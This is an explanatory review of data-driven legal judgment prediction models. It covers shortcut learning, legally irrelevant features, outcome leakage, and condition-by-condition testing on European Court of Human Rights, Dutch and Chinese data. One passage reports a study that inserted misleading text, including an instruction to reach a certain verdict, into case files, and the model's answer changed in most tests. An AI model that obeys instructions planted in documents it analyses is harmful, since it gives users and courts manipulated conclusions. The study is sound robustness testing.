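# The Limits of Purely Data-Driven Models of Legal Text: Irrelevant and Unlawful Features, Interpretability and Trust

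## What does a data-driven legal text model do?

Legal judgment prediction means assigning an outcome, such as a violation, a charge or a prison term, to a court case based on a text describing it. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, have built systems for courts in China, India, Switzerland, France and elsewhere. In their 2022 survey *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Feng, Li and Ng expect such systems to help lawyers analyse cases and to give the public cheaper legal advice.

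Most of these systems are purely data-driven, meaning they learn only from past cases and their outcomes, without any built-in legal rules or concepts. Courts publish thousands of judgments to learn from, and this approach avoids the long work of having experts encode legal knowledge by hand. But a model may rely on features that accompanied an outcome in past cases but are legally irrelevant to it, or that the law forbids a court to consider, such as the race of an accused person. A model can score well on past cases while relying on either kind of feature, so a high score doesn't show what it has learned.

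Much of the research concerns the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court publishes its judgments in a free database, HUDOC, and divides them into standard sections that a program can easily separate. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in a paper also titled *Legal Judgment Prediction*, found at least 27 papers that try to predict the Court's decisions.

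### From a judgment to a label

In *Savin v. Ukraine*, the European Court of Human Rights began its account of the facts with the applicant's year of birth, 1972, and his home city, Kharkiv. On the afternoon of 18 October 1999, he went to the Dzerzhynskyy District Police Station, where an investigator had summoned him as a witness in a fraud case. In February 2012, the Court held that the police's treatment of him there amounted to torture. According to *European Court awards compensation for police torture in Ukraine* (2012), a report from the Kharkiv human rights group KHPG, the judges unanimously found two violations of Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment and requires the state to investigate complaints of it effectively. They also found a violation of Article 5, the right to liberty.

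To turn this judgment into training data, a program extracts the facts section as the input and stores the outcome separately as the label. In the simplest version of the task, the label is either "violation" or "no violation", so all the Court's findings about Savin become the single word "violation". In a harder version, the label is the list of violated articles.

A classifier works on numbers, and the oldest way to get them from a text is to count words. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) took the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words, known as n-grams, and recorded how often each occurs in a case. Each case becomes a row of 2,000 numbers, which loses most of the word order. For example, "the officer struck the applicant" and "the applicant struck the officer" contain the same single words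 and differ only in their longer sequences.

A linear classifier then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is the frequency of an n-gram, w its weight and b a constant. The model predicts a violation when the score is above zero. Training sets the weights. Aletras and colleagues used a support vector machine, an algorithm that searches for the weights that separate the two classes by the widest margin, with a penalty for training cases on the wrong side.

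Suppose, with invented figures, that "beaten" has a weight of +0.8, "concussion" +0.6 and "lawyer" −0.3, and that the constant is −0.5. A text containing "beaten" twice, "concussion" once and "lawyer" three times scores 1.6 + 0.6 − 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.8, so the model predicts a violation. Nothing in the sum represents Article 3. If "Kharkiv" were more common in the violation cases, it could acquire a positive weight by the same procedure and serve as a shortcut.

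Newer models replace the counts with a vector for each word, a list of numbers that training adjusts until words of similar meaning lie close together. Feng and colleagues give the example of "dog" and "cat", which have zero similarity as separate entries in a word count but have similar learned vectors. What a model has learned about "bruises" can therefore carry over to "contusions", even if few training cases contain the rarer word. The model then combines the word vectors into one for the whole text and computes a score from it, much as a count-based model does from its counts.

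### Scoring the model on held-out cases

A model may memorise its training cases, so researchers test it on cases held back from training. Aletras and colleagues divided their cases into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021), a benchmark paper on Swiss courts, prefers a split by date, which it calls more realistic than a random one. A system used on a new case can only have learned from older cases. In *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (2019), Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras trained on cases up to 2013 and tested on cases from 2014 to 2018.

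Accuracy, the share of test cases a model labels correctly, is a misleading score when one outcome dominates. The Council of Europe reports in *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report* that 816 of the Court's 914 judgments in 2025 found at least one violation. A program that always answered "violation" would have been right 89% of the time.

Macro-F1 corrects for this. For each class, precision is the share of the model's answers of that class that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases of that class that the model finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over the classes, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. Take 100 test cases, 80 with a violation and 20 without:

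| | Always "violation" | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Violations labelled correctly | 80 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Non-violations labelled correctly | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| F1 for "violation" | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| F1 for "no violation" | 0 | 0.61 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

The classifier predicts "no violation" 26 times and is right 14 times, a precision of 0.54. It finds 14 of the 20 actual "no violation" cases, a recall of 0.70. Together, these give an F1 score of 0.61. The two programs have similar accuracy but very different macro-F1 scores.

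Neither score covers cases outside the test set, and most cases at the European Court of Human Rights are outside it. The Court decided 38,573 applications in 2025, only 7,011 of them by judgment (one judgment can cover many applications), according to its *Statistics 2025*. It declared the others inadmissible or struck them out. A person deciding whether to apply therefore can't estimate their chances from a model's score on published judgments.

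### How the Court reaches the same result

The Court reaches its finding differently. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how lawyers for the two sides argue before a body that has to assess evidence, determine which rules apply, apply them to the case and balance the legal and social values at stake. The lawyers also set the limits of the decision. *Claim my Case*, a paper on the lawyer's role, observes that judges consider both the facts and the rights the claimant has invoked, and decide which of those rights the state violated.

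The clearest example of applying a rule is Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Court's test in four steps: whether there was an interference with expression, whether it had a basis in law, whether it pursued a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. *Tergek v Türkiye* concerned printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners. Nobody disputed the legal basis, so the Court accepted it. On necessity, the Court held the interference proportionate because, unlike published books, a large stack of printouts can conceal messages from outside, and checking every page would place an unreasonable burden on prison staff.

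Because the Court gives these reasons in public, the losing side can see at which step the complaint failed, and a later applicant can argue that a case about books is different. The Court also ties its reasons to precedent. In the Article 10 judgments that Raina and colleagues collected, the Court cites 10 to 15 earlier cases on average in its assessment.

A classifier of the kind described above does none of this. Someone else has already established the facts in its input, which need not contain the applicable rule. Precedent affects the output only through weights fitted to old cases, and the model gives a label without reasons. Santosh and colleagues call this "effectively skipping legal reasoning", in contrast to systems that encode legal rules and factors explicitly.

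A model that skips the legal argument does not necessarily score lower. Aletras and colleagues trained separate models on different sections of the judgments, and average accuracy was 76% using the circumstances of the case but only 62% using the legal arguments. They took this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. The support is weak, partly for reasons they give themselves. Of their 584 cases, 360 had no section of legal argument. The Court also writes the account of the circumstances and chooses what to include, and the disputes that reach a judgment in Strasbourg may be mostly those in which the rules give no clear answer. The result shows that the Court's description of the facts correlates with its decisions, but not how the judges reached them.

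### What "prediction" can mean

In machine learning, a model "predicts" whenever it labels a case outside its training data, even if the court closed that case years ago. Lawyers use the word for statements about the future. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023) therefore distinguishes three tasks. Outcome identification means finding the verdict in a text that contains it. Outcome-based judgement categorisation means sorting decided cases by result, using the judgment with the verdict removed. Both deal with known outcomes and can help someone organise an archive or study a court's practice. Outcome forecasting concerns an open case and has to rely on documents that exist before the judgment.

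Labelling *Savin* from its facts section is categorisation, because the text comes from the same judgment as the finding of torture. Most of the research does the same. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that claim to predict court decisions and found that only 12 used data suitable for forecasting.

Deciding a case is different from forecasting it. The court's decision settles the matter and can prove a forecast wrong, and the court owes the parties reasons for its decision. Medvedeva and McBride hold that judges should base their decisions on law and not defer to machines, and they object even to a judge using a prediction to check a proposed ruling. They add that lawyers' own forecasts are rarely just "win" or "lose". A careful lawyer warns the client that the court may not accept the client's version of events, or that the law may change.

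### From word counts to language models

Researchers were predicting judges' votes in the 1950s and 1960s from variables such as the gravity of the crime. Aletras and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to predict ECtHR outcomes from text alone. Their 584 cases concerned Article 3, Article 6 (fair trial) and Article 8 (private and family life), with equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They used n-grams and "topics", which are clusters of n-grams that occur in similar cases. The best combination of features reached 79% accuracy.

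Some of the topics matched settled case law. Long prison sentences, for instance, pointed towards no violation of Article 3, which is what the Court usually finds in such cases. Another topic gave right answers for a reason with little legal content. It picked out cases about deaths, which the Court had handled under the right to life in Article 2 without examining Article 3 separately. Later researchers who tried similar methods on larger datasets consistently got lower accuracies, according to *The Judge Variable* (2025).

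In 2019 Chalkidis and colleagues moved to about 11,500 cases and to neural networks, including BERT, a language model trained first on a large body of general text and then on a specific task. On their test set, always answering "violation" gives a macro-F1 of 39.7 out of 100, and a classifier based on word counts gives 71.8. BERT scored only 17.0, because it accepts at most 512 word pieces and the descriptions of the facts ran to about 2,600 words. HIER-BERT, a hierarchical version that encodes each paragraph of facts separately and then combines them, scored 82.0.

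LEGAL-BERT, a variant trained on legislation, court cases and contracts, followed in 2020 and is still in use. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, assembled 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. On a balanced selection of these cases, LEGAL-BERT did better than two alternatives, including the newer ModernBERT.

A large language model does not need the user to supply labelled cases. The user describes the task in a prompt, and the model, which has learned much legal doctrine from its training text, writes an assessment and a verdict. Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the facts and the relevant national law from recent Article 10 cases. In the 22 cases they evaluated, its accuracy was 77% or 82% depending on the prompt, and always answering "violation" would have scored 77%. The better result beats that baseline by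 one case, which in a sample of 22 neither establishes nor rules out skill at forecasting.

A much larger test, on a harder target, also showed no clear advantage. In *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how much money the Court awards for suffering and humiliation, using a dataset of 14,575 cases. Always guessing the median award of the training cases gave an average error of about €11,000. The best of the prompted language models, which included GPT-5.4, reduced this to €10,800. CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees, reduced it to €9,900 using a table of case features.

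Anyone can inspect the weights of a linear classifier. Later models can't be read this way, and the study of how to find out what their outputs are based on is called interpretability. Much of it concerns rationales, the passages or grounds that support an outcome, which an expert may mark or a technique may attribute to the model. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, and it can convince a lawyer without being faithful.

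Chalkidis and colleagues gave an early example from another Kharkiv case, in which police officers beat the applicant for several hours and the Court found a violation of Article 3. They showed the attention weights of one of their networks, which are the numbers that set how much each word and paragraph contributes to the combined representation. "Concussion" and "bruises" had high weights, but so did "Kharkiv", the district police station and the city prosecutor's office.

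## Why can a model predict well without learning the law?

The high weights on "Kharkiv" and its police station may be an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a pattern that predicts the labels in a dataset but is not part of what the task is meant to test. Held-out cases rarely reveal a shortcut, because they usually come from the same court and contain the same pattern.

### Facts, style and outcome

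*Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem with four variables. C is the causal information, the facts that decide the case under the law. N is the non-causal information, everything else that shapes the text, such as grammar, the judge's writing habits and legally irrelevant personal details. T is the text, and Y is the judgment. C influences both T and Y, while N influences only T. In the paper's example, Bob, a 47-year-old white European man, robs Alice of her car. The robbery belongs to C. Bob's age, race and sex belong to N, as do function words such as "the" and "of".

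A model of the law should estimate P(Y|C), the probability of a judgment given the legally relevant facts. Training instead fits P(Y|T), the probability given the text, because nobody has separated C from the irrelevant content, N, in the data. The two probabilities differ whenever C and N are correlated. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Court decides 200 complaints and finds a violation in exactly the 100 where officers beat the applicant. Of those 100 texts, 60 mention Kharkiv, as do 20 of the other 100. The Court therefore finds a violation in 60 of the 80 cases that mention the city (75%) and in 40 of the 120 that don't (33%), although the city made no difference to any decision. A model that could always recognise a beating would gain nothing from the city's name. But judgments describe beatings in many different ways, which makes them harder to detect than the single word "Kharkiv",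 so the name is a useful clue.

The training objective doesn't distinguish between the clue and the reason. Chen and colleagues list 25 patterns of dependence that a model could learn among C, N and Y. By their count, 11 of these can reduce the training error to zero, but only one of the 11 is the pattern the law requires. Which one a model learns can depend on chance, such as the random order of the training cases. All 11 also score well on a test set drawn from the same source.

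Splitting the training and test data by date, as the Swiss benchmark does, helps a little. It lowers the scores of models that rely on short-lived shortcuts, such as the name of a city that produced many complaints in one decade, but it doesn't catch models that rely on drafting habits the Court keeps from year to year.

### What the law requires and what judges do

The defensible requirement is that once the legally relevant facts C are fixed, the legally irrelevant features N should make no further difference to the outcome Y: P(Y|C,N) = P(Y|C). Chen and colleagues write that under the rule of law N "has to be independent of Y", which is too strong statistically because N can be correlated with Y through C. In the Kharkiv example, the city and the outcome are correlated through the beatings. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' own example, male robbers may receive heavier penalties because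 they cause more serious harm, and a model could then associate the heavier penalty with sex.

The diagram describes how judges ought to decide, but some may not decide that way. If courts have punished one group more heavily for the same conduct, N did affect Y, and a model that uses group membership will predict those courts' decisions better than one that follows the law. The diagram also leaves out an arrow from Y to T. Judges often write the facts after reaching a decision, so the outcome can affect the text.

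Which details belong to N depends on the legal issue. Bob's age has no bearing on whether he committed robbery, unless he was a child, but it may decide a pension case. Identifying the details in N therefore requires applying a legal rule to the issue in dispute, which a word list can't do.

### Commas, articles and brackets

Chen and colleagues tested LEGAL-BERT on the Strasbourg cases that Chalkidis and colleagues had collected. They masked the words of a text one at a time and recorded how far the model's score for the correct label fell. Punctuation marks and function words dominated the 5% of words with the largest effect. In one case, removing a single opening bracket changed the prediction from no violation to violations of five articles. In another, removing one "the" added Article 5, on liberty, to a prediction that had included only Article 3.

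A prediction that rests on under 5% of the words isn't wrong for that reason alone, since a lawyer might also point to a few decisive sentences. The problem is which words the model relies on. The count of "the" is weaker evidence of this problem than it looks, because "the" is among the most common words in any English text. Chen and colleagues found that word frequencies in the top 5% followed the same distribution as in the training texts, as they would in a random 5% sample. It would be more telling if "the" appeared in the top 5% more often than expected from its overall frequency.

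The examples of reversed predictions are real errors, but they are rare. The paper's text reports that irrelevant changes alter LEGAL-BERT's predictions for at least 14.40% of judgments, but the results table shows that each type of edit changed fewer than 0.5% of its predictions on the Strasbourg data. Two other models, Longformer and BigBird, were much less stable, and masking a single word changed their predictions in about 14% to 18% of tests. Stability under such small edits is also little evidence that a model has learned the law, because a model that relied on the word "Kharkiv" would still make the same prediction if commas were removed.

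Chen and colleagues offer two remedies, both built on open information extraction, a technique that reduces sentences to triples of subject, predicate and object. The first, CIESAM, merges repeated triples, joins them into a shortened text and feeds this to LEGAL-BERT together with the original. The second, CASAM, changes LEGAL-BERT's attention weights, which link pairs of words. It leaves the attention score unchanged where the triples connect two words and multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1 elsewhere.

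Macro-F1 for the violated articles rose from 66.0 to 67.4 with CIESAM and to 68.5 with CASAM. CASAM was also at least as stable as LEGAL-BERT on this task, whereas CIESAM was slightly less stable in every type of test. These gains are modest. The tool sorts by grammar, so it can discard a stray "the" but keeps "the applicant lived in Kharkiv", which is a valid triple. To remove legally irrelevant facts, a program needs information about which facts the law makes relevant.

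### A benefit with six conditions

In an artificial dataset, the experimenter writes the rule and therefore knows exactly what a model should have learned. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon tried this in 1993 with a fictional welfare benefit, which pays pensioners the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated his experiment with modern software. A person is eligible only if all six conditions hold:

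1. She is a woman of at least 60, or he is a man of at least 65.
2. The person has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
3. The person is the patient's spouse.
4. The person is not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. The person's capital is below £3,000.
6. The patient is an in-patient and lives less than 50 miles away from the visitor, or is an out-patient at a distance of 50 miles or more.

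Twelve features describe the facts the rule uses, and another 52 columns contain random numbers as noise. Half of the 2,400 training cases are eligible. The ineligible half is split into six equal groups, and the program builds each group to fail one particular condition. It fills in the remaining features at random, so most ineligible cases fail several conditions, about four on average.

Bench-Capon's networks and those of Steging and colleagues both classified around 99% of new cases correctly. To see what their networks had learned, Steging and colleagues built test sets in which five conditions always hold and only the sixth varies. On the set for age and sex, the simplest network scored 52%, below the 57.5% it would have scored by answering "not eligible" every time. On the set for patient type and distance, it scored 50%, no better than chance.

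Some arithmetic, which is not taken from either paper, shows how the two results fit together. Take a case built to fail the age condition. Its contributions are random, and 6 of the 32 possible payment records contain at least four payments. It has a probability of 1/2 of meeting the spouse condition, 1/2 for presence in the country, and about 0.3 for capital, which the program draws from the range £0 to £10,000. The probability of passing all four is

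6/32 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.014.

The figure is the same for a case built to fail the distance condition. A network that applied only the other four conditions would therefore still refuse 98.6% of the cases in the two groups, though for a different reason from the one built in. The two groups make up a sixth of all cases, so the network would get about 0.2% of all cases wrong. Ignoring two of the six conditions barely lowers accuracy, which leaves training with hardly any error from which to learn them.

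More data of the same kind helps only partly, as the results for the simplest network show (accuracy in %):

| Training cases | Ordinary test | Test with one failed condition per refusal | Age and sex only | Patient type and distance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 2,400 with one failed condition per refusal | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
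| 50,000 with one failed condition per refusal | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

In the last two rows, every ineligible training case fails exactly one condition, so a network can't identify the case as ineligible from any other condition. A network trained on only 2,400 such cases learned the two difficult conditions far better than one trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, but it scored lower on the ordinary test (96.1% against 99.8%). A developer who chose between them by that test would have picked the network that had learned those two conditions less well.

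Steging and colleagues also checked that the networks could learn these conditions at all. They removed the noise and the other four conditions, leaving a benefit that depends only on age, sex, patient type and distance. The networks now scored about 98% or more on every test, even when trained on ordinary cases. This makes sense because, with only two conditions, a case built to fail one passes the other about half the time, so a network that left out one condition would misclassify roughly an eighth of all cases.

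### Dutch tort law

The welfare benefit is invented, but the same thing happened with a real rule. Articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code say when a person must repair damage they caused to someone else. Steging and colleagues reduced the two articles to ten yes-or-no features and five conditions: there must be damage, the act must have caused it, the act must be unlawful, the act must be imputable to the person (through fault, law or common opinion), and any statutory duty the person broke must exist to protect against this kind of damage. The ten features allow 1,024 different cases, of which 112 create a duty to repair.

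Networks trained on examples of all 1,024 possible cases made almost no mistakes. When trained on only 500 examples, which covered about a third of the possible cases, they scored 98% to 99% on an ordinary test. They scored 91% to 94% on the test set for imputability, but always answering "duty to repair" would have scored 87.5%. Nearly all their errors were in the other 12.5% of cases, where the act could not be imputed to the person. Steging and colleagues put the error rate in those cases at 87.5%, though their accuracy figures imply a rate between about half and three quarters. Either way, the networks mostly imposed liability where Dutch law excludes it.

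The cause is again a shortage of relevant cases. Of the 912 cases without a duty to repair, only 16 fail solely because imputability is missing. A training set of 500 cases with equal numbers of each outcome would contain about four of these.

Steging and colleagues turn this into a general method, which they compare to unit testing in software, where a programmer checks each component separately. The tester first measures the model's ordinary accuracy. If it is high enough, an expert chooses a legal condition and builds cases in which only that condition decides the outcome. The tester then checks whether the model gets those cases right. The method works for any kind of model because it uses only the model's answers. However, it requires someone who can state the legal conditions, and the cases in these experiments were tables of features, with no text to interpret.

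### The four elements of a crime

In *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?*, An, Huang and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to real text, using models that predict the charge from the facts of a Chinese criminal case. They assessed the models against the four-elements theory, under which a crime requires a subject (someone who can bear criminal responsibility), an object (the interest that the law protects), conduct and a mental state. For theft, these are a person aged at least 16, public or private property, the act of stealing a large amount or stealing repeatedly, and the intent to possess the property illegally.

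*JUREX-4E* (2025), a collection of expert descriptions of crimes, describes the four-element theory as dominant in Chinese practice but notes a continuing debate with a hierarchical theory, in which the questions have a fixed order. Such disputes affect a test built on legal conditions, though under both theories a person who lacks the required intent is not guilty.

An and colleagues tested five models, from older neural networks to BERT and Lawformer, a language model trained on Chinese legal cases. The models predicted the charge with 82% to 91% accuracy. Two law students then read 685 cases involving seven easily confused charges and marked which sentences concerned each element of the charge.

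In the first test, a probe, An and colleagues froze each trained model and fitted a simple linear classifier to its internal representation of each sentence, to see whether the classifier could tell the elements apart. For traffic accidents it reached F1 scores of 73 to 85, compared with 19 for random labels; for the other charges most scores lay between 50 and 73. An and colleagues conclude that the models can pick out the elements, but the probe did as well or slightly better on BERT and Lawformer before they were trained to predict charges. Ordinary knowledge of language is evidently enough to recognise that "car crash" describes conduct. A probe also shows only that a model contains information, which the model may not use when it predicts.

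Training Lawformer on charges even did some harm. One requirement for misappropriation of funds is that the offender fails to return the money before the investigation begins. After training, Lawformer's representations linked the phrase "did not pay back the money" to this crime even when the failure came after the investigation had started and so did not meet the requirement.

For the second test, An and colleagues rewrote the facts so that a different charge applied. Snatching a bag is forcible seizure, for example, but becomes robbery if the offender is armed. They made each change in two versions, one common in the case law and one rarer, such as "armed with a knife" and "armed with a baton". The table gives the percentage of 200 cases in which each model kept the old, now incorrect, charge:

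| Change of charge | Version | BERT | Lawformer | TopJudge | BiLSTM | FewShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcible seizure to robbery | rarer | 88.0 | 84.0 | 73.5 | 82.5 | 93.5 |
| Forcible seizure to robbery | common | 14.5 | 48.0 | 45.5 | 83.0 | 91.0 |
| Theft to robbery | rarer | 88.0 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Theft to robbery | common | 26.0 | 33.5 | 36.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 |
| Traffic accident to negligent homicide | rarer | 96.0 | 98.0 | 87.5 | 92.0 | 87.5 |
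| Traffic accident to negligent homicide | common | 79.5 | 97.5 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 84.0 |

In the forcible seizure cases, BERT kept the old charge 14.5% of the time when the text mentioned a knife and 88% of the time when it mentioned a baton. A model that had learned the rule about weapons would treat the two alike. In the last two rows, the rewritten accident happens on a road closed to public traffic, which takes it outside the traffic offence. Every model still kept the traffic charge in at least 79% of these cases.

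The third test concerned the presumption of innocence. An and colleagues deleted every sentence about one element of the crime and checked whether the model still predicted the same charge. Lawformer predicted the same charge in 92% of cases without the subject, 88% without the mental state, 84% without the object and 71% without the conduct. TopJudge did so in 57% to 77% of cases. Deletion raised the probability Lawformer gave to innocence, but seldom by enough to change the result.

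Even a perfect model would score above 0% on this test. If a man breaks a lock at night and leaves with the cash, a reader infers his intent without being told, and few readers would doubt that he is an adult. The scores for conduct are harder to justify, because a text with every sentence about the criminal act removed shouldn't support a charge at all. Even the model that kept its prediction least often did so more than half the time.

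### Learning from convictions only

One reason is the training data. *Beyond Guilt* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the public datasets for Chinese charge prediction consist entirely of guilty verdicts. A model trained on them divides its probability among the possible charges and cannot answer "none", so it will name a crime even when the facts describe lawful conduct, such as walking a dog.

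Adding an "innocent" label is only a first step. In a dataset of convictions, every element of the crime is always present, so checking for the elements never improves a prediction. The model only has to tell one crime from another, and the conduct is usually enough for that. The welfare benefit example is a milder version of this problem, because a single condition seldom decided the outcome. An and colleagues noticed that innocent cases were missing and searched Chinese prosecutors' decisions not to bring charges. Most of the suspects had avoided prosecution for other reasons, such as death, which left only 462 cases of real innocence. About half went into the training set, which was evidently too few to teach the models to check every element.

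Zhang and colleagues created cases with innocent defendants by having a language model rewrite half the cases in three existing datasets so that the accused had a defence. In one case, a man had felled more than ten cubic metres of timber, the threshold for the offence, and the rewrite reduced the amount to three. In another, an attacker became someone acting in self-defence. Other defendants became too young or too ill to be responsible. On the new data, the best of the existing legal language models had an F1 score below 0.3. Models trained on the rewritten cases did much better, including on cases from datasets they hadn't seen.

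Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured the false-guilty rate, the share of innocent defendants whom a model labels guilty. For a model trained by the method of Zhang and colleagues, the rate was 9% on rewritten cases like those in its training data, 48% on rewritten cases from another collection, and 83% on real acquittals from South Korea. Jeong and Lee conclude that the model had learned artificial signs of innocence. The change of country and language must also account for some of the increase, because the same model acquitted half of the guilty Korean defendants.

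Models without this special training did badly too. GPT-4.1 mini labelled 60% of the acquitted Korean defendants guilty, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 77%, when prompted to work through the elements of the offence, possible justifications and personal responsibility. Both models date from 2025, and later ones have overtaken them. Jeong and Lee blame the input as well as the training data. They argue that the facts in a criminal judgment largely follow the prosecution's account, even when the court acquits. If so, a model that treats those facts as reliable will predict guilt, and better knowledge of criminal law won't help much unless the model also allows for the slant in the text.

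### The same test on newer language models

In the closest parallel to the welfare experiment, *PROSE* (November 2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues built 11,478 pairs of Chinese cases covering 261 charges. The texts in each pair describe the same facts except for one legally decisive condition, so the charge holds in only one of them. Law students reviewed every pair, and a professor settled their disagreements. Steging and colleagues would recommend such training material, because a model cannot use any other condition as a proxy for the one that changed.

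Two open language models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, reached about 99% accuracy on new pairs after training on the verdicts. Wang and colleagues then tested them on 270 cases from other collections, each in four versions: with the full facts, with fewer facts that still prove the charge, with a decisive fact missing, and with only the accusation. Accuracy fell to about 50%. When the facts did not establish the charge, the models still affirmed it 94% to 97% of the time. Training had made this worse, raising the share of texts from the larger collection in which Qwen3-8B affirmed unproven charges from 63% to 96.5%.

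Wang and colleagues consider this consistent with the models having learned a shortcut from the way the pairs were made. A language model had written the innocent versions, often by adding a fact such as an attack that justified self-defence or a psychiatric report. A model can do well on such pairs by looking for an excuse and convicting when it finds none. The texts with missing evidence contain no excuse, so a model using this shortcut would convict. If this explanation is right, the models learned to put the burden of proof on the accused, even though the data was designed to teach them the opposite.

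As with the welfare benefit, the ordinary score was misleading. Wang and colleagues also corrected Qwen3-8B by editing its weights directly, penalizing changes to verdicts that were already right. The edited model scored only 91% on the pairs but 68% to 70% on the texts with varying evidence. It still affirmed almost half of the unproven charges.

Larger models not trained on a particular set of cases could still rely on legally irrelevant details, and researchers can test for this by changing N and holding C fixed. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) describes one such test. The experimenter replaces an irrelevant fact in a real judicial document with an alternative, then gives the model each version in a separate query so that it can't compare them.

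Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, tested GPT-5.2 both in this way and with changes that ought to alter the result. The model had to name the provisions that applied to short criminal cases. When a legally important fact changed, it scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its answer and 0.69 for naming the right provisions. When the researchers added irrelevant or misleading text, such as an invented authority or an instruction to reach a certain verdict, its answer stayed the same in only 6% of tests. These were deliberate attacks, so the 6% is poor evidence of how often an ordinary case file would mislead the model. But it makes the 0.74 weaker evidence that the model recognised which facts mattered, because a model that changes its answers so readily will often change them when it should.

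Their test on easily confused provisions, such as those on theft and fraud, involves no trickery. When at least one provision from such a group applied, GPT-5.2 selected exactly the right ones 59% of the time. It left out an applicable provision in 39% of cases and chose a similar but wrong one in 6%.

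## Do models read the outcome back out of the judgment?

The name "Kharkiv" helps a model only because it happens to be more common in one class of cases. Other information in a judgment predicts the outcome because it is written only after the court has decided the case, a problem called outcome leakage. A model that relies on this information can score very well on old cases, but a person with a pending case can't supply it.

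### How the result gets into the facts

Before a hearing, there is usually no agreed version of the facts. Medvedeva and McBride describe how the facts emerge during litigation. Each side answers the other's account and expands its own, witnesses may change their story at the hearing, and the court decides whom to believe. A judge writes the facts section only after this process.

Suppose an applicant says that officers beat him, and the government says he fell down the stairs. If the court believes him, the facts section may state that he suffered a concussion in police custody. If it doesn't, the section may say only that he "alleged" a beating, and then give the government's account of the fall. The choice of facts can also reveal the outcome. Courts report the facts that bear on the rules they consider relevant, so a judgment that rejects a complaint for missing a deadline may list many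 dates and barely mention the injuries. Medvedeva and McBride quote a description of such sections as "tailored for consistency with the decision". This isn't improper, since a judgment has to explain its result, but it makes the text a poor substitute for what the parties knew beforehand.

Tables of case features can leak the outcome in the same way. Medvedeva and McBride mention a model for construction disputes that uses the value of the claim. This value is available from the start if it is the sum the claimant asked for, but may not be if it is the sum established during the proceedings.

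The input text can also reveal the outcome more directly. According to *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021), the texts that Aletras and colleagues used in 2016 still contained arguments of the Court that referred to the outcome, which made their results too optimistic. A later study corrected this and reached an average accuracy of 75% over nine articles of the Convention.

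In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) measured how often the answer is printed in the text. One task was to classify Dutch documents as either court judgments or opinions by the Procurator General's office. A program that only searched the first 1,500 characters for the names of the two categories was right 96% of the time, against 50% for always giving the same answer. When Ovcharov masked those names, the accuracy of the language model Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy barely fell, perhaps because the name of the Procurator General's office remained in the document's header.

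Ovcharov also tested nine models on the outcomes of French cases, using only the facts section. The keyword search found nothing in these cases, and the best model reached 44%, compared with 32% for always choosing the most common outcome. The score may also be low because most of these cases come from the Cour de cassation. That court reviews how lower courts applied the law, so the facts would be a weak guide to its decisions in any case.

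### Scores on documents written before the decision

Medvedeva and McBride surveyed papers from 2014 to August 2023 and found 12 with data suited to forecasting, only seven of which used text. Another three relied on private data that outsiders could not check. The 12 papers covered nine courts and reported scores between 56% and 79%. Many of the other papers in the survey reported more than 90%, and one reported 99% for French courts. The 79% came from a model of asylum decisions that used the weather and news trends as inputs, so a model can avoid leakage and still use legally irrelevant features.

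The inflated scores matter because people may use the systems. Medvedeva and McBride point to ADELE, an academic website on Italian and Bulgarian VAT disputes where visitors can enter their own claims and receive a prediction. Its developers had not trained or tested it on such text.

The survey can't show how much of the difference in scores is due to leakage, because the papers also cover different courts and predict different outcomes. Medvedeva and colleagues came closer by using two documents about the same case. When the European Court of Human Rights wants a government to answer a complaint, it sends the government a summary of the applicant's account with a list of questions, and publishes both. The Court does this for roughly 15% to 20% of applications, often years before it decides them. For example, in a Hungarian case from 2014, it asked whether cramped prison conditions had subjected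 the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment.

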